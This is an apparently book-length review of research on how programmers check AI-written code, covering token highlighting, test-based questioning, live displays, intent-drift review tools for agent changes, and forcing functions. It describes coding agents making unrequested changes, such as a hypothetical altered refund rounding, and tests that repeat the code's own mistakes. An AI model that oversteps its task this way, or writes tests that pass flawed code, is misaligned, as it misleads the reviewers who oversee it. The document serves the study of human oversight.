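A tool can highlight the parts of a suggestion that most need attention, but it first has to identify them. Language models write code one token at a time, a token being a word, a symbol or part of a word. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of choosing which tokens to highlight. (Vasconcelos also led the maze experiments on over-reliance.) The generation probability is the probability that the model assigned to a token when it wrote it:

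*g* = *P*(token | context)

The edit probability is the probability that a programmer will change or delete the token. The researchers estimated it as

*e* = *k* / *n*

where *n* is the number of programmers who worked on the suggestion and *k* the number who edited that token.

These probabilities can single out different parts of the code. A model naming a variable could choose `result`, `output` or `unique`, so each name may have a low generation probability even though none is an error. But the model may be almost certain to write `sorted`, which a programmer with a list of phone calls would need to change.

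To estimate the edit probabilities, the researchers gave nine programmers faulty suggestions to edit from Codex, an early OpenAI code model. Six people worked on each suggestion. One version of the tool highlighted tokens that at least four of the six had edited. The other highlighted tokens with a generation probability below 0.694, a threshold that made the total amount of highlighting almost equal in the two versions. Thirty employees of a US technology company then did three tasks, one without highlights and one with each type of highlighting. They had ten minutes per task and could run their code and a set of tests.

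| Result | No highlights | Low generation probability | High edit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting by generation probability had no measurable benefit. When the highlights instead marked tokens with a high probability of being edited, participants finished significantly faster than with generation highlights and added significantly fewer characters than with no highlights. These edit highlights made editing more efficient, but the study does not show that they made the code more correct, because the difference in tests passed could be due to chance. Participants left 35.3% of the tokens with high edit probabilities unchanged when those tokens were highlighted,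 compared with 53.5% when they were not.

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that this was a best case, because their edit probabilities came from people who had worked on the same suggestions. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code. Much of the highlighting was also in one suggestion full of syntax that doesn't exist in Python, and current models rarely make such mistakes.

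Another drawback of learning from edits is that programmers don't edit errors they don't notice, so the tool learns to leave those errors unmarked. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) instead compares faulty programs with minimal repairs to learn which tokens needed changing. In one example, a program by GPT-4o needs a single repair, to a `>=` sign. The method doesn't depend on programmers noticing errors, but somebody still has to establish that the training programs were faulty.

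Neither method can highlight code that is missing. One of Codex's suggestions added a zero to the end of every answer, and the edit highlights marked that zero. Deleting the zero was enough for the program to pass the tests, but it still lacked a line for one special case. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted the program without that line, as did two of the eleven without highlights. Several participants said they took the absence of highlights as a sign that the code was correct.

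Generation probabilities can also mislead because models can be confident in code that is wrong. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examined the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program, where one would expect errors to show up. On one set of programming problems, two of the models were more confident about these tokens in their incorrect programs than in their correct ones. The models include older ones such as CodeLlama, so the pattern may differ in the strongest systems, but a designer shouldn't assume that a program is safe because the interface marks nothing in it.

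### Showing the choices that matter

HiLDe, the tool that Anaya González and colleagues built, adds alternatives to the highlights. It works like this:

1. At each point in a suggestion, the tool collects other tokens that the model considered.
2. It has the model finish the line from each of them, to see what the code would have been.
3. A second model explains how each alternative differs and rates whether the difference matters to the program's behaviour or is only a matter of style.
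4. The tool combines these ratings with the first model's uncertainty and highlights a handful of important choices.
5. If the programmer picks an alternative, the tool rewrites the code from that point on.

In the duplicate-removal example, HiLDe might highlight `sorted` and offer a version that begins with `list`, with a note that the `list` version keeps the items in their original order. The programmer would then learn that they can choose whether to sort the items.

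Eighteen programmers, 16 of them students, used HiLDe for two security-related tasks and the assistant that offered five complete versions for two others. Their code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the other assistant, a significant difference. With HiLDe, they also spent about twice as long on a suggestion before accepting it (76 seconds versus 36). Everyone who used the other assistant for a task involving passwords stored them insecurely, because it never suggested the safer methods that HiLDe listed.

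The effect may be smaller in everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks likely to produce insecure code and the tool's instructions leaned towards security. HiLDe supplied explanations along with the alternatives, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A list of alternatives can also lead to a partial fix. In one task, a program had to check that a file was inside a permitted folder. Participants often picked a safer function from HiLDe's list, but none used the one that would also have stopped an attacker from using a link to a file outside the folder. The only person who fixed the problem completely used the ordinary assistant and had looked up the documentation.

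### Watching the code run

Live programming spares the programmer from imagining what code does. The editor runs the code on an example after every change and displays the values of its variables next to each line. Suppose a suggestion goes through the list and adds each value to `result` unless it is already there. The display for [3, 1, 3, 2] would include these values:

| Value read | `result` afterwards |
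|---|---|
| 3 | [3] |
| 1 | [3, 1] |
| 3 | [3, 1] |
| 2 | [3, 1, 2] |

The second 3 changes nothing, so she can see that this program keeps first copies.

Ferdowsi and colleagues gave eight programmers an editor with such a display. Nine others used the same editor without it, and had to click a button to run the code and add print commands to see any values. Everyone received five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. One task was to find the most frequent pair of letters in a text, breaking ties alphabetically, and none of the suggestions was correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct.

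Three people without the display unknowingly submitted a faulty program for the letter task. One hadn't run the code, and the other two had each tested only one suggestion and overlooked the tie. Nobody with the display made this mistake, and five of the eight found the problem because they saw two pairs with the same count. In the dog task, three people without the display ran out of time before they finished evaluating the suggestions, while everyone with it finished.

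Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that live programming can reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. Their evidence is suggestive but weak, since on each task the difference between three failures in nine and none in eight could be due to chance. They also define under-reliance loosely, counting participants who ran out of time even though they hadn't rejected a correct suggestion. There is better evidence that the display made checking easier. In the dog task, its users spent a significantly smaller share of their time reading suggestions (a median of 14% against 30%) and reported less mental effort and frustration.

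A live programming display shows only what happens to the inputs the programmer tries. With [1, 2, 2, 3], all three ways of removing duplicates give [1, 2, 3], so she wouldn't learn whether they keep the original order. She also has to know that she wants the original order, or she may accept a sorted list. Live programming needs a complete, runnable program, and it doesn't necessarily help her repair a faulty one.

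Some coding tools have a preview that shows where a suggestion would change the code, but not what the code does. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that offers suggestions unprompted, with such a preview in some versions. Programmers completed 12–18% more tasks with this assistant than with an ordinary chat assistant. This result measures productivity, not how many faulty suggestions the programmers caught.

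### Asking about an example

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that chooses which input the programmer checks. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every program on every test, asks the programmer whether the most informative test is right, and discards the programs whose results conflict with her answer. It can then repeat this with another test.

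The tool scores each test as

*s* = min(*P*, *F*) / max(*P*, *F*)

where *P* is the number of remaining programs that pass the test and *F* the number that fail it. A score of 1 means that the test splits the programs evenly, so either answer eliminates half of them. If all the programs pass or all fail, the score is 0.

Suppose the tool has ten programs for removing duplicates, of which five keep first copies, three sort the list and two keep last copies. Five of them pass the test that [3, 1, 3, 2] should give [3, 1, 2] and five fail, so the test scores 1. All ten pass the test that [1, 2, 2, 3] should give [1, 2, 3], so it scores 0, although a programmer writing her own test might easily choose it. If she answers yes to the first test, only the programs that keep first copies remain. If she answers no, the other five remain and she needs another question. In a second version of TiCoder,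 she can type the output she wants, and [1, 3, 2] would leave only the two programs that keep last copies. Both versions make her think about order, even if she hadn't considered it before.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions with 15 programmers. Each person did three tasks, with a different assistant for each, and had to identify the correct program among five suggestions. With TiCoder, they first answered questions about two tests and then chose from the suggestions that remained.

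| Result | Five suggestions, no questions | Yes/no questions | Typing the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

Only the yes/no version led to significantly more correct answers. Both versions significantly reduced the workload, and neither took measurably longer than working without questions. This is encouraging for such a small study, but the researchers had selected tests that would eliminate one or two of the faulty suggestions, and real tests may be less useful. Nine of the 15 participants were academics, although *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes the participants as professional developers.

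A proposed output can influence how people answer. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the output for [1, 2, 4, 6] correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrongly typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had proposed 3, participants might not have caught the mistake. In another task, however, everyone with the yes/no version noticed that both proposed outputs were wrong. A wrong answer makes the tool discard every correct program, so users should be able to skip a question when they are unsure.

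To test the method on hundreds of problems, the researchers replaced the user with a reference program that always answered correctly. On one set of short Python problems, a single yes/no question increased the share that GPT-4 solved from 67.1% to 81.6%. Four more questions raised it only to 83.7%. For about 13% of the problems, questions could not help because none of GPT-4's 100 candidate programs was correct.

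It also matters that TiCoder runs the tests. In a separate trial, the researchers put all the tests for each problem into GPT-4's prompt, and the programs it wrote still failed on nearly a fifth of the problems. Designers therefore can't assume that a model will follow an example that the user has confirmed.

The more recent *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) tries to get more information from each answer. It groups candidate programs by what they do to a whole class of inputs, then asks the user to choose between the groups. In its example, the user decides whether a table should have one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. For a program that removes duplicates, one such question could settle whether to keep the first copy, keep the last copy or return the items in sorted order.

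*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) tested another way of guiding users through a check, using GPT-5.4. The method produced correct programs more often than earlier methods that rely on user feedback, both with eight real users and with simulated ones. The advantage of involving the user seems to persist with a much newer model, though eight people are too few to show how large it is. Some programs were still wrong after correct feedback because the model did not make all the changes the feedback required.

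### What examples leave out

When a programmer confirms an example, she confirms only the behaviour it covers. If she approves [3, 1, 2], she has decided the order but not whether "Ann" and "ann" count as duplicates in a list of names. She may not think about capitalization until a customer appears twice.

Some differences between programs don't show in their output. The program that compares each value with the results so far gives the same answer as `dict.fromkeys`, but for 100,000 different values it makes about five billion comparisons and is far slower. Output tests can also miss security flaws. In the HiLDe study, 70 of the 72 solutions passed all the basic tests supplied with the tasks, yet many contained vulnerabilities. For problems like these, an explained alternative is more useful than another test of the output.

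Tests can also repeat the misunderstanding in the code, especially when one model writes both. Suppose all ten candidates sort the list, and the model also writes a test that expects [1, 2, 3]. Every program passes, so a tool that runs the tests automatically would report success. TiCoder could still show this test to the programmer, who might object, but it prioritises tests on which the candidates disagree, so this one would score 0. A designer could reduce this risk by taking candidates from several models, though these may share the same assumption, or by having the tool always ask about order when a function returns a list.

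Interfaces for short suggestions can combine these aids without using all of them every time. If candidate programs produce different results, the tool should ask the programmer about an example before it shows any code, because her answer may spare her from reading several wrong versions. When she is using an unfamiliar library, she will probably learn more from a live display than from reading the code. Alternatives with explanations are worth the extra time for choices that affect security or speed. Several of HiLDe's users valued it for unfamiliar work but preferred the ordinary assistant when they wanted a quick answer, which is reasonable for a script they will run only once.

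## Reviewing large code changes from AI agents

Suppose orders at an online shop sometimes fail because the payment company is slow to reply. A programmer asks a coding agent to retry these payments, and it returns 640 changed lines in 14 files. With a change this large, unlike a short suggestion, she has to work out why the agent edited each file before she can tell whether it should have. She may have several more changes this size to review that day.

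### Why large changes are hard to judge

When an agent writes a code change, it makes most of the design decisions, and the programmer sees them all at once in the finished code. She doesn't already know why each part is there, as she would if she had written it herself. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about working with agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One compared reviewing an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting. Another wanted to make only a very small edit, such as changing a font size, but had to spend "quite a bit of time" understanding the code first.

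The reasons for a change can also be hard to find, because they may be spread across a planning document, a task description and dozens of messages to the agent, none of which appear in the diff. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review. Some writers complained that they had to reconstruct the intent behind AI-written code before they could check the code against it. Others said that clean, professional-looking code made them less vigilant.

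When a programmer asks an agent to fix one function, it may also alter others. Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees therefore felt they had to review the whole change again after every attempted fix.

### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that oversight begins well before there is code to review. Developers set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent and split it into small pieces to test separately. Some wrote the most important lines themselves and left the rest to the agent. They rarely watched the agent as it worked, though they could, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. Most of what the developers described was review after the agent had finished.

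Even then, they didn't always read the code. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the change and the agent's summary. When they didn't know a programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, but could say only that the lines "looked legit".

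Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, but most of the shortcuts rely on the agent that wrote the code. It also produces the plan, the summary and often the tests, so these may repeat its misunderstanding. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so the study is better evidence of how people avoid large changes than of how they review them.

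Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). To review an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 38% relied on automated tests. Of the respondents, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% struggled to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging.

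About half of respondents (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. But half also said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful responses. The survey is good evidence that developers find large changes hard to review, but it can't measure how many faults they miss.

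### When code arrives faster than people can read it

In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of this problem at one software company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues usually review before it is merged into the shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this goal after ten months, when it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

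Review capacity did not keep up with the volume of code. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the additional ones were larger. Within months of the announcement, automated tools reviewed more pull requests than people did. The people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

Neither the share of changes that the company later reversed nor fixes after merging rose. Perhaps the missing comments had never caught many faults, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones. But reversals count only the faults that somebody notices, and much of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended. If the number of pull requests doubles, an unchanged reversal rate also means about twice as many reversals.

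Evidence on whether human review is declining in public projects is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in their GitHub sample had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. However, they cite another study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

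Whether agents' code gets more independent review than people's code also depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who ran the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review if that developer counts as independent, but less if she counts as the author. She didn't write the code, but she has an interest in finishing the task, so counting her as independent seems too generous.

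Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and had a commercial interest in some of the findings, such as that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Another finding is more useful to designers: 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

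### Comparing a change with its intent

An interface can help reviewers by collecting the scattered intent and comparing it with the code. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe ARCTIC, a system at Meta that looks for intent drift, meaning a gap between what the developer wanted and what the agent did. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the developer's conversation with the agent, any plans, the description of the change and linked documents. It lists what the developer was trying to achieve. The model doesn't see the code, so it can't mistake what the agent did for what the developer wanted.
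2. A separate agent sees the code but not the conversation or the description, and lists what changed in plain language. Maddila and colleagues call this backtranslation.
3. A model compares the two lists. It judges whether the code meets each aim and looks for risky changes that nobody requested, then gives a drift score from 0 (perfect alignment) to 100.
4. Another tool, Spotlight, proposes the parts of the change that most need human attention. A second pass discards weak proposals, and the interface shows the most severe of the rest, with reasons.

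In the shop example, the first list might include the requirement that customers not lose their orders when payments are slow. If the second list included a new way of rounding refunds, the comparison should show it as an unrequested change. The programmer would then know to ask about it before reading any code.

The evaluations of ARCTIC mostly measured whether it agreed with people:

| Test | Result | What it measures |
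|---|---|---|
| Inferred aims for 121 AI-written changes, against a researcher's list | About 88% of the inferred aims were on the list, and the tool found about 88% of those listed | Agreement with one person's reading |
| Drift ratings for 118 changes, against human ratings | The same category, out of five, for 64% of changes | Agreement with human raters |
| Spotlight's top five findings on 208 changes with known problems | At least one in the right place for 9.8% of changes (3.0% for Meta's older AI reviewer) | Agreement with past reviewers' comments |
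| Changes that Meta reversed after release | 0.33% of changes the author reviewed with ARCTIC, 0.17% of standard changes | Faults that got through, though only roughly |

Maddila and colleagues emphasise a different measure for the drift ratings, a weighted agreement of 0.907. One can write it as

*κ* = 1 − *D* / *E*

where *D* is the average squared distance between the model's category and the human's, and *E* is the average one would expect if the model's ratings were shuffled at random among the changes. A rating one category away from the human's adds 1 to the total distance, and a rating two categories away adds 4. The high score therefore means that when the model disagreed with people, it was usually by a single category.

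The test set also raised the score, because the researchers chose changes so that all five categories were well represented, which makes *E* large. If most changes in everyday work have little drift, *E* would be smaller there, and similar errors would give a lower score. The model was least accurate for moderate and significant drift, where a reviewer may find it hardest to decide what to do.

Even a perfect drift score would not show that the code is correct. Suppose the agent's code gives each payment attempt a new reference number. If the payment company took the money the first time but its reply got lost, it will treat the retry as a new payment and charge the customer twice. The programmer never mentioned double charges because the need to avoid them seemed obvious. The drift score could still be zero, since the code can meet every aim she stated.

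Backtranslation also produces a summary, which can leave things out. A list of changes in 640 lines might not mention the one line that creates a new reference number. The model would then have nothing to compare with the programmer's intent, even if they had asked it to prevent double charges.

### Pointing to the code that needs scrutiny

Spotlight could still draw attention to that line, because it checks the code for errors as well as for mismatches with intent. Maddila and colleagues tested it on real AI-assisted changes at Meta where human reviewers had left comments that required action. On about nine in ten of the changes with problems, none of its top five findings pointed to a place where a reviewer had found one. It did better than Meta's older AI reviewer and took less than a minute instead of nearly six.

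This test can't measure how many faults Spotlight helps people catch. If Spotlight found a serious bug that the original reviewers had missed, the test would count the finding as wrong. Measuring faults caught would require planting known errors in agents' changes and comparing reviewers with and without the tool, which Maddila and colleagues did not do.

An empty list of risky places can also mislead reviewers. At Meta, authors could release some changes without a colleague's prior review if the drift was low and Spotlight marked nothing. But Spotlight scored only 0.582 for recognising that a change with known problems needed a comment. If that score is the share of such changes it flagged, it missed about four in ten. Programmers in the earlier highlighting experiment assumed unmarked code was correct, and authors who want to finish a task have even more reason to assume this.

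Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has attributed a defect to a self-reviewed change, but Meta reversed these changes about twice as often as standard ones. The difference could be due to chance, since both rates are very low and the researchers don't say how many changes were self-reviewed. Still, one would expect fewer reversals among changes that had passed additional checks, so the figures don't support the conclusion that self-review maintains quality.

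The researchers also tested whether seeing the drift score led authors to improve their changes. They took 193 changes that had a drift score above 25 and compared each with its next version. The score fell by 5.76 points more for authors who saw it than for those who didn't. The reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, and the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.05. Authors chose whether to use the interface that showed the score, so those who saw it may already have been more careful. The study also measured improvement with the same AI-generated score, not with the number of faults.

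Spotlight's priorities may still be useful. It concentrates on correctness, security and performance because Meta's older AI reviewer commented heavily on style and conventions. Security accounted for 2.0% of that tool's comments, compared with 19.1% of human comments. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the human sample contained only comments that led to improvements, while the AI sample contained every kind of comment. Among AI comments that code authors acted on, 20.1% concerned security. The older tool's main fault may have been that it made so many other comments that the useful ones were hard to find.

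### Showing where a change fits

A reviewer who knows which lines changed may still not know what else they affect. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, tested an interface that adds a graph of the project to the usual chat window:

1. A language model reads the project's files and divides them into no more than eight modules according to what they do, such as "Payments" or "Refunds". It also records which files and functions belong to each.
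2. The interface draws each module as a card, with labelled arrows to show how the modules work together.
3. While the coding agent works, the cards for the files it is reading or editing blink.
4. When it finishes, the model updates the graph. The changed modules stay highlighted until the developer's next action, and a separate list records what the agent added, altered or removed.

Clicking a card or arrow opens an explanation. In the shop example, a highlighted "Refunds" card would show the programmer that the agent had changed more than payments, which she might miss in a list of 14 file names. An arrow from "Payments" to "Accounts" would remind her to check whether a retried payment is recorded twice in the accounts.

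Chou and colleagues randomly assigned 16 developers to use either the full interface or the same interface without the graph. Everyone extended a program that turns plain text into web pages, in three 15-minute tasks that each built on the one before. Participants had tests to check whether the program worked. They then answered questions about the code.

| Result (medians unless stated) | With graph | Chat only |
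|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built (0–16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Points for relationships between parts, whole group | 37 | 27 |
| Points for exact locations in the code, whole group | 7 | 17 |
| Additional time on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 min | 4.5 min |
| Trust in the agent (4–20) | 17 | 18 |

The graph didn't measurably improve participants' overall understanding. Those who had it appeared to learn more about how parts of the program related to each other and less about where to find them. That could be a good trade-off, since it's easier to search for a function than to work out how six files work together. However, participants could look at the graph while answering questions, so some may have read the relationships off the screen. Also, an AI model scored the answers, and no person scored them independently.

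The steadier pace on later tasks is the more promising result. Participants with the graph may have carried their understanding from one task to the next, while the others had to rebuild it. However, Chou and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and each group had only eight people, so the result needs to be replicated.

The study provides little evidence on whether the graph helps people find faults, because every participant passed all the tests in every task and the researchers did not evaluate code review. After the 19 requests that updated the graph and named the affected modules, participants opened or searched for one of those modules only nine times before moving on. All eight people with the graph admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. They still wanted diffs and tests, because the graph showed where the agent had worked but not whether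 the work was correct.

An AI model defines the graph's modules and assigns files to them. If the model put the refund code under "Payments", the programmer would see one highlighted card and have no reason to suspect that the agent had changed refunds. The limit of eight cards makes such groupings more likely in large projects.

### Reviewing one change step by step

None of these aids tells the programmer whether to approve the payment change. She can review it in five steps, with or without them.

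She writes down the intent before she opens the diff. The shop should retry a payment up to three times if it gets no reply, must never charge a customer twice, and should otherwise work as before. Her request to the agent didn't include the rule against charging twice. If she had read the code first, she might have thought only about whether the retries worked.

Next, she splits the change by purpose:

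| Part of the change | Size | Requested? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that retries payments | 90 lines in 2 files | Yes | Customers pay twice |
| A new name for the payment function | 300 lines in 9 files | No | Part of the site still uses the old name |
| A new way of rounding refunds | 50 lines in 1 file | No | Customers get the wrong amount back |
| Tests | 200 lines in 2 files | Yes | They share the code's mistakes |

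The largest part is the easiest to check, because software can confirm that only the name differs. The retry code is the riskiest, so she reads all 90 lines of it. She finds that each attempt gets a new reference number, so the payment company would treat each retry as a new payment.

To check for the problem, she then runs the code with a pretend payment company that takes £40 but loses its first reply. The shop tries again, and the pretend company records two £40 payments. The agent's own tests all passed because they counted a payment without a reply as failed.

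Finally, she decides on each part separately. She approves the new name, removes the refund code and sends the retry code back to the agent. She doesn't fix the retry code herself because the reference number may need to be stored with the order, and she isn't sure what else that would affect. She explains the fault to the agent and includes her test, which the next version has to pass.

When the agent returns a corrected version, the reviewer compares it with the version she has already read, not with the original program. If the agent changed 25 lines, she sees those 25 lines, including any in files she had approved. She still has to consider how they affect the rest of the code, but she doesn't have to read everything again.

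The four parts would have been easier to review if the agent had delivered them separately. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees split tasks beforehand for this reason. An interface could suggest such a split before the agent starts or group the diff by purpose afterwards. An AI would also choose the groups, so the interface should make it easy to see lines that fit no group.

### Reading every line or choosing what to read

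The programmer read only part of the change closely. Many developers would object to this, and one told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." This developer's coworkers made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. A single line can also do great harm, and a reviewer who reads selectively may miss it.

Many of the writers in Agarwal and colleagues' sample argued that close reading not only finds faults but also gives a team a working knowledge of its own code. Without it, the team builds up comprehension debt, a gap between what its members understand about the program and what they need to understand to maintain it. Even attentive reviewers can build up this debt if they check only the general approach. The argument is plausible, and reviewing less may also weaken the skills that review requires, but these are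 practitioners' claims, not measured effects.

The case for selective review starts from the shortage of time. A reviewer who must approve everything may end up skimming everything. Suppose she has a fixed amount of time and can either skim all the code or read selected parts closely. Selecting catches more serious faults if

*s* × *d*<sub>close</sub> > *d*<sub>skim</sub>

where *s* is the share of serious faults that are in the selected parts, *d*<sub>close</sub> the chance of finding a fault by close reading, and *d*<sub>skim</sub> the chance of finding it by skimming. Say these chances are 60% and 20%, and she has time to read a quarter of the code closely. If she picks that quarter at random, it will contain about a quarter of the faults, so she will find 15% of them and would do better to skim. If she picks parts that contain 70% of the faults, she will find 42%. Reading everything closely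 would find 60%, but it would take four times as long.

Reviewers who check only some of the code can't yet rely on an AI ranking to choose which parts to read. Spotlight's results are too weak, and reviewers can't tell from a ranking when it has missed a fault. A fixed rule based on the kind of code is safer. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should review changes to payments, permissions, database structure and interfaces that other programs rely on. His company would profit from less human review elsewhere, but the list makes sense because faults in such code can do great damage and may be hard to undo.

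A team should still read every line of the code on such a list, and of any change its members will need to understand later. It can use drift scores and AI findings to choose what else to read, but not to skip code the rule selects. If there is still too much to read, it can ask its agents for fewer or smaller changes. It should also closely read a random sample of the low-risk changes, or it will learn about their faults only when something breaks.

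Gill said that most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the option to skip review until their record improves. Few companies could enforce such a rule today, since only 22% of respondents in the survey CodeRabbit sponsored said their organisations track the defects that escape review.

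## Using questions and delays to prompt thought

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a question or a delay, that makes the user think before going on. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or rule out an alternative. Source links and diffs make checking easier, but a programmer can still approve an agent's change without reading it. A forcing function requires some effort from everyone, including people who would have skipped the check.

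| Form | What the judge in the getaway case might have to do |
|---|---|
| Answer first | Write down what she expects to matter for the sentence before the summary appears |
| Wait | Spend 30 seconds with the case file before the summary appears |
| Ask for the AI's answer | Start from the file, and click a button if she wants the summary |
| State a reason | Type her reason for accepting the summary |
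| Answer a question about the output | Say what the summary tells her about why the driver took part |

Answering before seeing the AI's output protects against anchoring, because the judge has her own view to compare with the AI's. A delay gives her time to form a view but doesn't ensure that she does. Asking her for a reason or posing a question after she has seen the output can't prevent anchoring, but it can direct her attention to a particular AI choice. The Duolingo proctors who had to find independent evidence before upholding an alert, which in effect meant stating a reason, rejected more of the fake alerts.

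### Delays and advice about meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the first three forms with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

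The simple designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

| Result | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
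| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove | | 64% | 48% |
| Got both ingredients right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The three forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, with no measurable difference among them. But people who used them still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions, and when the AI was wrong they did much worse than people who had no AI.

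Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the gain on wrong suggestions probably came with a loss on right ones. If *A* is accuracy on all questions and *A*<sub>w</sub> accuracy when the AI was wrong, accuracy when it was right is

*A*<sub>r</sub> = (*A* − 0.25 *A*<sub>w</sub>) / 0.75

This gives about 72% for the simple designs and 67% for the forcing designs. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest that forcing also led people to reject some good advice. Participants may have become more suspicious of the AI in general rather than better at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones.

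Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Their main evidence is that people who liked and trusted a system less did better when the AI was wrong. This could be due to differences between people rather than designs, since someone who distrusts an AI will follow fewer of its errors whatever the design. On average, participants liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

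The researchers also split participants into halves by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed such thinking more, and from 3% to 6% in the other half, where the gain was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could therefore widen the gap between the two groups. The gap looks much smaller for the simpler task of finding the ingredient to remove, where both halves improved substantially (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The half who enjoyed thinking more also liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less.

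### Questions about an AI's plan

None of those designs asked about the suggestion itself. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about an AI's plan, the list of steps that many systems now show with their work. Each of the 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as a report on an app's reviews. Three of the plans had a planted fault that carried over into the draft: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

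After reading the plan and draft, each participant did one of four things:

- 45 people answered questions about assumptions. They picked a step and said what the AI had taken for granted, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- 50 people answered what-if questions. They chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 people answered both kinds, starting with assumptions.
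- 60 people just clicked "Proceed".

Everyone rated how ready the output was before and after this stage and then wrote feedback on it. The researchers compared the feedback with the planted faults and measured over-reliance as

*O* = *m* / *n*

where *n* is the number of faulty outputs that a group reviewed and *m* the number that its members wrongly accepted. Under-reliance was the share of sound outputs that they wrongly rejected.

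| Measure | Highest | Lowest | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | What-if | Assumptions | Assumptions and what-if |
| Under-reliance | No questions | Assumptions | None |
| Accurate feedback | Assumptions | What-if | Assumptions and what-if |
| Changed readiness rating | Assumptions | No questions | Assumptions and no questions; assumptions and what-if |

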